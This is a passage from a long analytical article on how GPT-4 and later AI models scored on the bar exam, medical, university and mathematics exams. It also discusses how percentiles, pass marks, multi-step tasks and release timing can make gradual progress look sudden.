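This reply doesn't deal with the main problem, the large share of repeaters in February. For GPT-4 to reach the 90th percentile of first-time takers, the pandemic would also have had to lower their average from about 288 to about 253, assuming the same spread of scores. That is below the pass mark in every state that uses the exam. Higher essay scores would help GPT-4 more, but they depend on the grading that Martínez also questioned.

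### Whether the scores themselves are right

Martínez repeated that part of the test by buying the official MBE questions and running GPT-4 on them 50 times, with two prompts and five settings for how random its answers were. GPT-4 averaged 75.6%, almost the same as the 75.7% that Katz and colleagues found. Neither the prompt nor the randomness setting made a significant difference.

Larger changes to the prompt did matter. GPT-4 got 70.9% right when he simply asked it to answer the question, and 79.5% when he put it in the role of a bar candidate and included several worked examples. Among first-time takers, those results are at about the 64th and 87th percentiles on the MBE. Since changing the prompt moved the same model by 23 percentile points, small differences between models may not mean much. The MBE jump from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 was far larger than 23 points.

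Repeating the test cannot rule out that GPT-4 had seen the questions in training. OpenAI searched for them and found no matches, but according to *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025), outsiders cannot verify that.

On the written parts, Martínez had three objections to the grading:

- Official graders work from detailed guidelines and a list of points for each question. Katz and colleagues reported no such rubric. They compared the models' answers with "good" answers published by Maryland, whose marks are unknown.
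- Official graders are trained for this exam. The two authors were legal experts but did not report any such training.
- Official graders first mark 30 sample essays without knowing who wrote them, and compare their marks until they agree on a standard. The two authors did not start by grading blind.

In the published version, Katz and colleagues acknowledged they could not replicate the official process. They said they had debated each mark and tried to be somewhat conservative. According to them, other people who looked at a selection of the answers gave marks at least as high.

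The conversion from marks to points is another problem. Katz and colleagues' totals fit a simple proportion, since GPT-4's mark of 4.2 out of 6 is 70% and it received 70% of the 200 written points. States instead scale written marks to match the distribution of MBE scores. The simple proportion seems reasonable for an answer that just passes, because it turns a mark of 4 into 133 points, half of New York's pass mark of 266. There is no similar check for marks around 3, like ChatGPT's, so GPT-3.5's total is uncertain too.

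GPT-4 would still have passed in most states if its written score had been 28 points lower, but a much smaller loss would have lowered its percentile considerably. Martínez calculated that losing nine points would move it from the 42nd percentile of first-time takers to the 24th on the written parts. On the whole exam, his bell curve would put it at about the 52nd percentile after losing nine points and about the 39th after losing 20. GPT-3.5 was already so close to the bottom that stricter grading could hardly lower its percentile, so if the grading was too lenient, correcting it would shrink the jump by almost as much as it lowered GPT-4's percentile.

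Martínez doubted the essay marks partly because GPT-4 had not improved on GRE Writing or the AP English exams. Those exams are weak evidence about legal essays, since graders gave GPT-4 very high marks for its written answers in AP history and art history. The multiple-choice half avoids this problem because it has an answer key and an outsider has reproduced GPT-4's result. On that half, the jump was 73 percentile points, from the 6th to the 79th, measured against first-time takers.

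## What has happened to exam scores since GPT-4?

Scores on exams that mostly test knowledge have risen slowly since GPT-4, which already did well on many of them. The next large rises were in competition mathematics, programming contests and graduate-level science, and came with the first reasoning models in late 2024. By 2026, the best models scored close to full marks on many exams written for people.

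### GPT-4o and the bar exam

OpenAI released GPT-4o, a faster model that also handles speech, in May 2024. In *Putting GPT-4o to the Sword*, Shahriar and colleagues gave GPT-4o 20 official sample questions for the MBE, the multiple-choice half of the bar exam. It got 15 right, or 75%, about the same as GPT-4's 75.7%. But with only 20 questions, a model with a true score anywhere from about 53% to 89% could plausibly get 15 right, so the test could easily have missed a gain or loss of 10 points.

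Other comparisons between GPT-4o and GPT-4 gave mixed results. GPT-4o scored 83% on sample questions from the first part of the US medical licensing exam, compared with 90% for GPT-4 in an earlier study. It scored 85% on a mock exam for financial analysts, compared with 73% for GPT-4. The models answered different sets of questions, so their scores are only roughly comparable.

### What a reasoning model does differently

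An ordinary language model starts writing its answer right away, while a reasoning model first works through the problem in a long chain of thought, which users normally see only in summary. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced the first of these reasoning models, o1.

GPT-4 could work step by step when prompted, as it did on OpenAI's multiple-choice exams. With o1, OpenAI began using reinforcement learning to improve the chain of thought itself. OpenAI says o1 learned to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into easier ones and try another approach when the first one failed.

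Developers can therefore raise a score in two new ways, by giving the model more reinforcement learning before the exam or by letting it work longer during the exam. OpenAI tested both on the AIME, a 15-problem mathematics contest for American high-school students who did well on the AMC 10 or 12. Accuracy rose smoothly as the compute used for either one increased.

One model can have several scores on the same exam, depending on how many attempts it gets and how the final answer is chosen. On the 2024 AIME, o1 solved 74% of the problems with a single attempt at each. It solved 83% when OpenAI took the most common of 64 answers, and 93% when OpenAI used a trained scoring function to choose from 1,000. Comparisons between generations can therefore be misleading if the models had different numbers of attempts.

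### Where the next large rises came

OpenAI compared o1 with GPT-4o on a range of tests, giving each model one attempt per question. The tests included GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and MATH, a set of competition math problems.

| Test | GPT-4o | o1 | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 12% | 74% | 3.0 |
| MATH | 60.3% | 94.8% | 2.5 |
| GPQA Diamond, physics | 59.5% | 92.8% | 2.2 |
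| GPQA Diamond, chemistry | 40.2% | 64.7% | 1.0 |
| GPQA Diamond, biology | 61.6% | 69.2% | 0.3 |
| MMLU | 88.0% | 90.8% | 0.3 |

(Elsewhere in the same post, OpenAI puts GPT-4o's AIME score at 9.3%, which would make that gain slightly larger.)

MMLU rose by less than three percentage points. Even in log-odds, which allow for the lack of room above 88%, its gain was only a tenth of the gain on the AIME. Biology scores also rose little, though they had plenty of room to improve. The new training seems to have helped most on questions that take many steps of calculation, and much less on questions where the main difficulty is knowing a fact. Mistakes in MMLU's answer key may also have held its scores down.

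On GPQA Diamond as a whole, o1 scored 77.3%, up from GPT-4o's 50.6%. People with PhDs whom OpenAI recruited to answer the questions scored just under 70%, according to a news report quoted by Human Progress. By December 2025, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 93.2%, according to OpenAI's *Advancing science and math with GPT-5.2* (2025).

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were both below the 5th percentile on Codeforces, the programming contest site. GPT-4o had a rating of 808 (11th percentile) and o1 had 1,673 (89th), a rise almost as large in percentiles as the famous one on the bar exam. The earlier results from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave little reason to expect this. OpenAI may not have calculated all the ratings in the same way, but a difference in method is unlikely to account for 78 percentile points.

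AIME answers are whole numbers, so contestants don't have to write proofs. In early 2025, models were much weaker at writing proofs than at finding answers. *MathArena* (2025) tested 30 models on 149 problems from five recent competitions, chosen to avoid contamination. The best models, including o3, often beat the top 1% of human participants, but they scored below 25% on the USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), whose six problems require full proofs.

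A year later GPT-5.4 scored 95% on the new USAMO, according to Enterprise DNA's report of MathArena's results. A panel of three AI models marked the proofs. The next-best model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 74%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 47%, so the leading models' scores still differed widely.

Progress at the International Mathematical Olympiad was less abrupt. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that two of its specialized systems earned 28 of 42 points in 2024, the silver-medal standard, and that a new model reached the gold standard in 2025. Google and OpenAI both solved five of the six problems that year and scored 35, according to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*. Google's score therefore rose by seven points, the value of one problem.

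Scores on programming olympiads rose in a similar way. OpenAI trained a version of o1 further for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, and it placed in the 49th percentile under contest rules. In 2026, Vals AI, a company that tests models, ran newer ones on three years of olympiad problems. GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon got full marks, even on the 2026 problems, which came out after both had finished training.

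### Medical, university and law exams

Few researchers have given exactly the same exam questions to every generation of GPT models. The closest substitute is a yearly exam that different teams have given to the models available at the time.

Spain has one of the longest records. Its doctors take a multiple-choice exam called the MIR to compete for specialist training. García-Hidalgo and colleagues, whose own study appears below, cite a score of about 51% for GPT-3.5. GPT-4 got 86.8% of the text questions right on the 2022 exam, according to *Evaluating the Efficacy of ChatGPT*. Benito, Isla-Jover and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4o and OpenAI o1 Performance*, used the exam from January 2025:

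| Who answered | Right, of 176 text questions |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 158 (89.8%) |
| o1 | 163 (92.6%) |
| Panel of specialists | 166 (94.3%) |
| Average candidate | 100 (56.6%) |

The specialists taught at a company that prepares candidates for the exam, and they could consult books and each other. GPT-4o and o1 differed by five questions, which was not statistically significant. But o1 was far better than GPT-4o at mathematics and physics at the time, so anyone who tracked progress by the MIR alone would have missed the improvement that came with reasoning models.

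On the January 2026 exam, GPT-5.2 scored between 96.6% and 99.5%, depending on its settings. The biggest change was on questions with images. GPT-4, tested in Spanish, had correctly answered 13% of 23 such questions. The 2026 exam had 24, and GPT-5.2 missed at most one of them in its best run, since it made only one mistake on the entire exam.

A second series of scores comes from Japan, where the Tokyo AI company LifePrompt has tested ChatGPT on the national university entrance exam each year since 2024. IntelliNews' *ChatGPT breezes through Japan's university entrance exams* (2026) reports that ChatGPT scored 66% in 2024, 91% in 2025 and 97% in 2026 in the subjects that applicants to one of the University of Tokyo's most competitive humanities programs usually take. A score of 89% would have given a human applicant about an even chance of admission in 2026.

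The slowdown is much milder in log-odds than in percentage points. The gain fell from 1.7 to 1.2 in log-odds, and from 25 to six in percentage points.

The University of Tokyo also sets its own exam, with written answers. GPT-4 failed it in 2024. Two years later, GPT-5.2 scored 503 of 550 on the science version, 50 points more than the best human applicant, according to Kyodo News' *In Japan, ChatGPT tops 2 universities' entrance exams*. These totals include the national exam. Teachers from a large cram school marked the written answers. ChatGPT's score in mathematics for science applicants rose from 38 to a perfect 120 in one year, according to Asia News Network's *ChatGPT 'passes' U. of Tokyo's entrance exam with top score* (2026).

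It isn't clear whether o1 passed in 2025. Kyodo News reported that it did, but Asia News Network quoted a LifePrompt official as saying that ChatGPT had not come close enough. Essays were still a weak spot in 2026, when GPT-5.2 earned only 25% on essay-style questions in subjects such as world history. GPT-4 had done well on American history essays, so the subject alone doesn't explain the low score.

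In law, early versions of ChatGPT averaged about a C+ on final exams at the University of Minnesota. University of Maryland professors tested GPT-4 Turbo, an update of GPT-4, in late 2023, and it got grades from B+ down to D. The same professors tested o3 in spring 2025, and it got three A+s, an A, an A−, two B+s and a B, according to TaxProf Blog's *AI Gets Its First Law School A+s (And An A In Tax)* (2025).

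The professors could explain two of o3's three lowest grades. In administrative law, o3 had not seen a recent Supreme Court decision that overturned a central precedent. In secured transactions, the professors had forgotten to give it part of the instructions.

When Blair-Stanek and Tobin repeated the experiment in spring 2026, GPT-5.5 did about as well as o3, with two A+s, five other grades in the A range and a B+. They suggest that law exam performance may have reached a plateau, but say the sample is small enough for this to be noise. The exams were also new each year, which could affect the comparison. The grade ceiling of A+ doesn't explain the result, because six of GPT-5.5's eight grades were below it.

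Newer models do not always beat older ones. *LegalScore* (2025) tested 14 models on ten sittings of the 80-question multiple-choice part of Brazil's bar exam. GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged 44 right answers and GPT-4o averaged 66, but o1-mini, a small reasoning model released after GPT-4o, averaged 49. Small models generally retain fewer facts, and o1-mini's longer reasoning apparently could not make up for that on an exam about Brazilian law.

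### Exams with no room left

Researchers call a test saturated when the best models score too close to the maximum for it to distinguish between them. Epoch AI sorted its collection of competition mathematics problems by difficulty on a ten-point scale. Several models scored above 95% at every level from 2 to 5. At level 6, GPT-5 scored highest, with 69%. But it solved every problem at that level at least once in four attempts, so Epoch AI attributes the gap to unreliability rather than inability.

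Test providers have been dropping saturated tests. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, combines tests into an index. The "legacy" evaluations on its *Intelligence Benchmarking* page include GPQA Diamond, the 2025 AIME, MATH-500 (a selection from MATH), MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) and LiveCodeBench (a programming test). Of these, only the AIME is an exam that people take, and the index now contains no such exams. Coding and office work, such as producing files for a business project, together make up half of the index's weight.

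The list is only indirect evidence of saturation, because a test can also become legacy when a new version replaces it. For example, Artificial Analysis moved Humanity's Last Exam, a test for AI models, to the list and now uses a version with 1,000 questions.

### What is hard for people and what is hard for models

When a model gets nearly everything right, the few questions it misses can show whether it resembles a very strong human candidate. García-Hidalgo, Carpio-Salmerón and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models*, using the 839 valid four-option questions from Spain's January 2026 entry exams for specialist training in medicine, nursing, psychology and pharmacy.

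One study tested 12 configurations: GPT-5.2 at three levels of reasoning effort and three of Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models, each with a neutral prompt and an expert one. The best configuration, GPT-5.2 at high effort, answered 94.8% of questions correctly, only one percentage point more than the 93.8% it got at low effort with the same prompt.

For the 828 questions with complete data, the team compared the share of people who answered correctly with the share of the 12 configurations that did. The rank correlation between the two was 0.40. It would be 1 if the order of difficulty were the same for people and models, and about 0 if the two orders were unrelated.

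Part of the reason is the ceiling. All 12 configurations got the same 668 questions right, and those questions cannot be ranked by difficulty for models. To allow for this, the team simulated a world in which models are simply better candidates than people. In that world, every question has the same relative difficulty for both, and models have a fixed advantage, Δ:

log-odds for models = log-odds for people + Δ

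If Δ were 3, for example, models would get a question right 95% of the time when people got it right 50% of the time, and 83% of the time when people got it right 20% of the time. The team set Δ to reproduce the models' actual average score and ran the simulation 2,000 times. The expected correlation was 0.63, and no run gave a correlation as low as 0.40.

The simulation also predicted about 51 questions that most people would get wrong and every configuration would get right, but there were actually 147. No question was easy for people and hard for most configurations. The simulation produced that result too, so the result is weak evidence about how models differ from people.

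The models resembled people more in which wrong options they chose than in which questions they got right. When a model answered incorrectly, it chose the most popular wrong option among people 64% of the time. This is almost exactly the rate we would expect if models spread their mistakes across the wrong options in the same proportions as people.

The team also checked whether superficial clues revealed the answers. A simple program that used features such as the length of each option got 34% right, compared with 25% for guessing, and models did not clearly do better on the questions the program could solve. These clues therefore cannot explain scores above 90%.

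These results come from one run of each configuration and from only two companies' models. They are inconsistent with a uniform advantage, but other explanations based on a single scale of difficulty could still fit. Contamination is also possible, since the models could have seen similar questions from earlier years.

### Uneven gains between generations

Models also improve at different rates on different kinds of task. *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues, 2026) tested models on an adapted version of a standard human intelligence test. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o scored at or above the 99th percentile in verbal comprehension and in working memory, which is the ability to hold and rearrange information. Both scored below the 1st percentile in reasoning about pictures.

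The team then wrote a harder test with nine parts and 428 questions, and gave it to six of Google's Gemini models. These were a smaller and a larger model from each of three generations, although the paper calls them six generations. The table shows some of the results for the three larger models.

| Task | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 96.7% | 97.8% | 99.5% |
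| Reversing a list of numbers | 55.6% | 88.9% | 100% |
| Algebra puzzles in words | 61.5% | 89.7% | 97.4% |
| Algebra puzzles in pictures | 28.2% | 69.2% | 97.4% |
| Completing a visual pattern | 35.6% | 62.2% | 80.0% |
| Finding what is missing from a picture | 55.1% | 63.3% | 79.6% |

The algebra puzzles use the same mathematics whether they are presented in pictures or in words. In one puzzle, the model has to work out which shapes would balance a scale, given how other shapes balance. Gemini 1.5 Pro did more than twice as well when the puzzle was in words. OpenAI's models, from o1 to GPT-5.4, were similarly uneven on the visual tasks.

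Galatzer-Levy and colleagues suspect that the design of these models limits their visual reasoning, and that scaling alone may not fix it. Their results only partly support this. The gap between the two kinds of algebra puzzle closed within two generations, with Gemini 3.1 Pro doing equally well on both. Scores for finding the missing part of a picture also improved, but more slowly. Each visual task has only 39 to 49 questions, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

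Average scores can hide these differences, which makes exam results harder to forecast. Judging by vocabulary scores alone, Google's models seemed to have nothing left to gain in 2024, but most of their improvement on picture puzzles was still to come.

### Whether an exam gain carries over to work

A bar exam tests a few hundred points of law. Employers also treat a passing score as evidence of skills that were not on the exam, because someone who passes has usually spent years learning to read cases, write arguments and deal with people. This inference may fail for a model that reached the same score in a different way.

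*Investigating LLM's Problem Solving Capability* (2026) summarizes legal scholars' version of this objection. Like Martínez, these scholars point out that the bar exam is in effect open-book for a model. They add that it doesn't test strategic judgment, dealing with clients or ethical decisions. Satoshi Kurihara, who heads the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence, told Kyodo News something similar about the University of Tokyo results, comparing the models to calculators, which nobody expects to compete with people at arithmetic.

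García-Hidalgo and colleagues provide some empirical support for this argument. If models found the same questions hard as people do, it would be more reasonable to assume that they also resembled people in what the exam doesn't cover. That assumption looks doubtful because the correlation between question difficulty for models and for people was 0.40. The team concludes that the exams may be valid for choosing human doctors, but that a model's score doesn't show whether it is clinically competent.

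Exam scores can still be used to compare two models, even if they don't mean the same as a person's, as long as models with better scores also tend to be better at other things. There is a good deal of evidence that they are. When OpenAI introduced o1, the new model beat GPT-4o in mathematics, science and programming, and in 54 of the 57 subjects in MMLU. Scores on different tests tend to rise together, and researchers use this pattern to build capability indexes.

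The tendency has exceptions. In blind comparisons, people preferred o1-preview's answers, from an early version of o1, by a large margin for data analysis, coding and mathematics, but not for some writing tasks. Other tests also differ from real work, so a scientist's experience is a more direct sign. Andrew White, a chemist quoted by Human Progress, said that chatbots had improved disappointingly little at supporting scientific work in the year and a half after GPT-4, and that o1 changed this. His impression matches the science scores, which also jumped with o1.

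Medicine has the strongest evidence of carry-over. Researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center tested o1-preview on tasks closer to a doctor's work and published the results in *Science* in April 2026. Reason magazine described them in *AI Is Already Beating Human Doctors in Medical Tests* (2026):

| Task | o1-preview | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Listing possible diagnoses for published cases | 78% included the right one | about 30% |
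| Deciding on next steps in five case descriptions | 89% average score | 34% |
| Diagnosing emergency patients at triage | 67.1% exact or very close | 55.3% and 50% |

In the emergency cases, the graders did not know which diagnoses came from the model. The model also did better on these cases than an earlier language model, a difference that a nearly saturated exam such as the MIR could easily have hidden. The comparison still leaves out much of a doctor's job, because the model worked from written information and did not examine patients, question them or bear responsibility for a mistake.

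Results in law are more mixed. LegalBench is a collection of small legal reasoning tasks that a lawyer might do as part of a larger job. On Vals AI's *LegalBench* ranking from October 2026, GPT-5 scored 86.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol, released about a year later, scored 87.0%. The top score was 88.6%, and the best 27 models were within four percentage points of each other. The flat scores fit the plateau that Blair-Stanek and Tobin saw in law exams. They could mean that models have stopped improving at such tasks, or that most of the questions models still get wrong have debatable answers.

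In *AI Is Crushing Law School Exams*, Best Law Firms contrasts o3's A+ grades with the errors and court sanctions that law firms, including large, elite ones, have faced after using AI. These cases don't establish an error rate because they don't show how often firms used AI safely, and many may involve models older than o3.

Exams and courts treat mistakes differently. A student who cites a case that doesn't exist may lose a few marks and still get an A, but a lawyer who does the same in a court filing can be fined, however good the rest of the document is. An exam score is an average over many answers, so a model can improve its score without becoming reliable enough to work unchecked.

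## Can steady improvement look like a step?

A model that improves steadily can appear to leap ahead if people see its progress only through percentiles, pass marks, long tasks or occasional releases. Percentiles largely explain why GPT-4's bar exam result stood out from its other results. None of these effects explains why GPT-4 improved so much on nearly every test at once.

### Percentiles

Martínez estimated that people taking the bar exam for the first time average 287.6 points and that GPT-4 scored at the 62nd percentile of this group. This implies a standard deviation of about 34 points, or possibly 35, since his figures are rounded. If the first model in a series scored 213, as GPT-3.5 did, and each later model scored half a standard deviation (17 points) higher than the one before, the sixth model would reach GPT-4's score of 298.

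| Score | Standard deviations from the average | Percentile | Result in New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| 213 | −2.2 | 1st | Fail |
| 230 | −1.7 | 4th | Fail |
| 247 | −1.2 | 12th | Fail |
| 264 | −0.7 | 24th | Fail |
| 281 | −0.2 | 42nd | Pass |
| 298 | 0.3 | 62nd | Pass |

Each gain is 17 points, but the first raises the model's percentile by about three points and the last by about 20. An extra point near a score of 213 moves a model past only about 0.1% of candidates, compared with about 1.2% near the average.

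Percentiles can make a gain look sudden, but only if scores actually rose. The rise from 213 to 298 was large, at 2.5 standard deviations. On a bell curve, a gain of that size adds the most percentile points when it is centered on the average, where it runs from the 11th percentile to the 89th. OpenAI reported almost exactly that rise. The February candidates it apparently used for comparison had a lower average than first-time takers, which put the midpoint of GPT-4's gain close to the middle of the group. A model that started at the average and gained the same 85 points would have risen only 49 percentile points, from the 50th to the 99th.

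### Pass marks and grades

A pass/fail result shows progress only when a model crosses the pass mark. In the table above, the first three gains leave the result at "fail" and the fourth changes it to "pass", although nothing special happens between 264 and 281.

Counting passes across many exams reduces this effect but does not remove it. Suppose a model takes several hundred exams with a pass mark of 60%, and its marks vary around its average with a standard deviation of eight percentage points. If its average is 40%, it passes fewer than 1% of the exams. At an average of 50% it passes about 11%, at 60% it passes half, and at 70% it passes about 89%. Equal 10-point rises in the average therefore raise the pass rate by about 10, 39 and 39 points. This is probably part of the reason GPT-3.5 passed none of the 297 Polish specialist exams and GPT-4 passed 184.

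Each grade boundary works like a pass mark, and when grades cover wide ranges, the size of a gain is uncertain. In AP Physics 2, GPT-3.5 got a 3 and GPT-4 got a 4. By OpenAI's percentile ranges, that gain could be anything from almost nothing to 54 percentile points. An unchanged grade can also hide a gain. Both models got a 2 in AP English Language, a grade that covers 30 percentile points.

A single question can change a grade. In AP Microeconomics, the text-only GPT-4 got a 4 on the full exam, but a 5 when OpenAI removed the one question it had found in the training data. On a chart that plots the bottom of each grade's percentile range, as OpenAI's does, that is a difference of 22 percentile points.

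None of this affects GPT-4's 85-point gain on the bar exam, because the exam reports scores on a 400-point scale. The pass mark matters only for the headline that GPT-4 passed and GPT-3.5 failed.

### Tasks with many steps

Some tasks earn credit only if every step is right. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and the task has k steps, its chance of getting the whole task right is p to the power k:

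P(whole task right) = pᵏ

| Chance of getting each step right | 5 steps | 10 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 17% | 3% | 0% |
| 80% | 33% | 11% | 0% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 8% |

On a 10-step task, raising accuracy per step from 70% to 80% adds only eight percentage points to the score. Going from 80% to 90% adds 24, and going from 90% to 95% adds 25, even though that improvement is half as large. The rise begins later for longer tasks. A model has an even chance of finishing 10 steps once it gets 93.3% of steps right, but it needs 99.3% for 100 steps.

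Small tests make the rise look even more abrupt. A model that gets 70% of single steps right will solve about one in 35 of the ten-step tasks. On a test with 50 such tasks, it has roughly a one-in-four chance of scoring zero and appearing unable to do them at all.

The formula assumes that all steps are equally hard, that errors are independent and that the model never recovers from an error. Reasoning models often recover, so the formula underestimates their success on long tasks.

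In *Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage*, Son, Ko and Choi (2025) found a pattern that may come from accumulated errors. They wrote software that generates questions about Korean customs, with worked solutions of up to seven steps. In one question, someone says on Korea's National Foundation Day in 1993 that their birthday was the day before yesterday. The model has to give the lunar calendar date three days after that birthday. It must recall that the holiday falls on October 3, count back to October 1, count forward to October 4 and convert that date to the lunar calendar.

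Models trained with relatively little compute scored close to zero. Beyond a certain amount of compute, scores rose sharply, and o1 scored highest, at 45%. Son and colleagues also had GPT-4o identify the step where each incorrect answer went wrong. They then fitted a straight line to the accuracy at each step of all but the top five models. The line correctly predicted the top five's accuracy at every step except the last. In one of the two sets of questions, the last step is a simple division, which smaller models can usually do. Son and colleagues therefore suspect that errors had accumulated and that no new ability had appeared.

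Their data fit this explanation only loosely. Accumulated errors should bend the curve a little more at each step, but the straight line failed only at the end. Each set also had just 50 questions, which makes scores near zero imprecise. Researchers still disagree about how many reported emergent abilities come from scoring rules of this kind.

The bar exam leaves little room for this effect, because its essays earn partial marks and each multiple-choice question counts separately. A question can still take several steps of reasoning, but would typically take far fewer than 10.

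### Release dates

Outsiders usually learn how good a model is when the developer releases it. GPT-4 came out three and a half months after ChatGPT, so the 85-point gain on the bar exam seems to have happened at about 24 points a month.

The models finished training further apart than that. The GPT-3.5 model behind ChatGPT finished in early 2022 (OpenAI, 2022), and GPT-4 finished in August 2022. If "early 2022" means January to March, the gap was five to seven months, and the rate was 12 to 17 points a month. Neither date is exact for this purpose, because both models then went through months of post-training. *GPT-4*, OpenAI's post announcing the model, says the company spent six months adjusting GPT-4's behavior and describes GPT-3.5 as a "test run" of the training system later used for GPT-4.

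Because of the delay before release, outsiders were also trying to predict something that had already happened. When Bommarito and Katz made their 18-month forecast at the end of December 2022, GPT-4 had finished training four months earlier. For the biology olympiad, OpenAI used a version of the model from December 16, 2022, which was 16 days after ChatGPT's release.

Long intervals between observations also make gradual progress look like jumps. A half-trained GPT-4 would presumably have scored somewhere between GPT-3.5 and the finished model, but OpenAI published no exam scores for such versions.

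On some tests, other developers' models filled the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. OpenAI compared GPT-4 with the best results from outside the company, including systems built or tuned for a particular test. The last column shows how far the best outside result had already moved from GPT-3.5's score toward GPT-4's, measured in log-odds.

| Test | GPT-3.5 | Best outside result | GPT-4 | Share of the gap covered |
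|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (writing short programs) | 48.1% | 65.8% | 67.0% | 93% |
| GSM-8K (grade-school math) | 57.1% | 87.3% | 92.0% | 76% |
| WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) | 81.6% | 85.1% | 87.5% | 55% |
| MMLU (57 academic subjects) | 70.0% | 75.2% | 86.4% | 26% |
| ARC (grade-school science) | 85.2% | 86.5% | 96.3% | 7% |
| HellaSwag (everyday common sense) | 85.5% | 85.6% | 95.3% | 1% |

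On DROP, a reading comprehension test, a specialized system had scored higher than GPT-4. Someone tracking the best score by any system would have seen a small step in programming, a moderate one in grade-school math, and a large one in common sense.

Many of the outside results came from specialized methods. The HumanEval result, for example, used GPT-3.5 with an added procedure that generated tests and used them to choose among candidate programs. General-purpose models covered less of the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The best outside model given only a few examples in its prompt scored 70.7% on MMLU and 58.8% on GSM-8K, barely above GPT-3.5. GPT-4's lead on those two tests was therefore new for a general-purpose model.

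On the bar exam's multiple-choice questions, Claude 1.3 scored 73.0%, which is between ChatGPT's 49.2% and GPT-4's 75.7% but much closer to GPT-4's. *Claude 2* (Anthropic, 2023) reports this score, along with 76.5% for Claude 1.3's successor. Anthropic published these figures in July 2023, four months after GPT-4's release, so nobody could have used them to anticipate GPT-4's score.

### The same gains in log-odds

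If GPT-4 had made an unusual leap in law, its gain on the bar exam should also stand out when measured in log-odds, which don't depend on how well human test-takers do. That comparison works best for the multiple-choice half, where the score is the share of questions answered correctly.

Multiple-choice scores need one more adjustment, because a model that knows nothing still gets some questions right. If c is the chance of guessing correctly, the corrected log-odds are:

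ln((p − c) / (1 − p))

With four options, c is 0.25, so a score of 50% corresponds to knowing the answer to a third of the questions and guessing the rest. The correction matters most for low scores, where guesses make up a larger share of the right answers.

| Test | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Gain in log-odds | Gain after correction for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-8K | 57.1% | 92.0% | 2.2 | |
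| Leetcode, easy problems | 29% | 76% | 2.0 | |
| ARC | 85.2% | 96.3% | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| HellaSwag | 85.5% | 95.3% | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| **Bar exam, multiple choice** | **49.2%** | **75.7%** | **1.2** | **1.5** |
| Leetcode, medium problems | 10% | 26% | 1.2 | |
| MMLU | 70.0% | 86.4% | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| HumanEval | 48.1% | 67.0% | 0.8 | |
| WinoGrande | 81.6% | 87.5% | 0.5 | 0.6 |

The bar exam is in the middle of the list. After the correction, it ranks second among the five multiple-choice tests, so its gain was fairly large but not exceptional. The uncorrected gain would fall from 1.2 to 1.1 if the starting score were 50.3%, the best score of another GPT-3.5 model on an older practice exam.

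Some of the other gains are less comparable than they look. OpenAI included some of GSM-8K's practice problems in GPT-4's training data. It also had GPT-4 work through the test problems step by step, a method its table doesn't list for GPT-3.5. Those differences probably inflated the gain of 2.2. Errors that accumulate over several steps explain little of that gain. If every problem took four steps, the scores would correspond to 86.9% and 97.9% per step, which is still a gain of 2.0. On HumanEval, a quarter of the problems had appeared in GPT-4's training data, but leaving them out reduces the gain only from 0.8 to 0.7.

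The bar exam stood out because of the people who take it, as a comparison with the GRE's quantitative section shows. The text-only GPT-4 raised the share of correct answers by almost the same amount on both tests, from similar starting points.

| | GRE Quantitative | Bar exam, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| Questions right | 42.5% to 67.5% | 49.2% to 75.7% |
| Gain in log-odds | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Percentile | 25th to 62nd | 6th to 79th |
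| Gain in percentile points | 37 | 73 |
| Gain in standard deviations among people | 1.0 | 2.4 |

The bar exam percentiles are Martínez's estimates for first-time takers. One standard deviation among people is about 11 percentage points of the questions on that exam and about 25 on the GRE section. That makes sense because nearly everyone who takes the bar exam has finished law school, and most have taken a preparation course, while people applying to graduate school include physicists and historians, whose mathematical training differs greatly. The same improvement therefore took GPT-4 past about twice as many people on the bar exam as on the GRE section.

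### Why did everything rise at once?

A gain of 1.0 in log-odds multiplies the ratio of right to wrong answers by 2.7. GPT-4 gained about that much or more on tests of law, science and common sense, which have little in common. The share of wrong answers fell from 51% to 24% on the bar exam's multiple-choice questions, from 30% to 14% on MMLU and from 14.5% to 4.7% on HellaSwag.

Percentiles and pass marks cannot explain the gain in the share of questions a model gets right, because neither affects that share. Most of these tests also ask for a single answer, so the need to complete long chains of steps explains only a limited part of the gain. Release dates affect how fast the gain appeared, but not how large it was.

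To tell whether the gain was unusually large, a forecaster needs at least one earlier generation's score on the same questions. Katz and colleagues had one for the bar exam, because they also tested a version of GPT-3, which got 34.2% right. ChatGPT got 49.2%, a gain of 15 percentage points, and GPT-4 gained another 26.5. Katz and colleagues thought the curve resembled the nonlinear improvements researchers had seen on other tests.

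After the correction for guessing, the two gains are 1.2 and 1.5 in log-odds, which is much closer to a straight line. But GPT-3's score was only nine points better than guessing, so if its true score were up to three points higher or lower, the first gain could be anywhere from 0.9 to 1.7. The correction also assumes that a model guesses at random whenever it doesn't know the answer, but GPT-3.5's second choices were right more often than chance. And the correction can't be applied to the three smaller models that Katz and colleagues tested, because those models scored below 25%.

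GPT-4 may have gained only a little more over ChatGPT than ChatGPT had over GPT-3, but in months instead of years. The most obvious explanation is a large increase in training compute, but OpenAI never published how much GPT-4 used. Two or three scores on one exam are also weak evidence of how much a whole generation improved. The overall gain is easier to judge by combining many tests on a common scale.

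## Do abilities appear suddenly as models grow?

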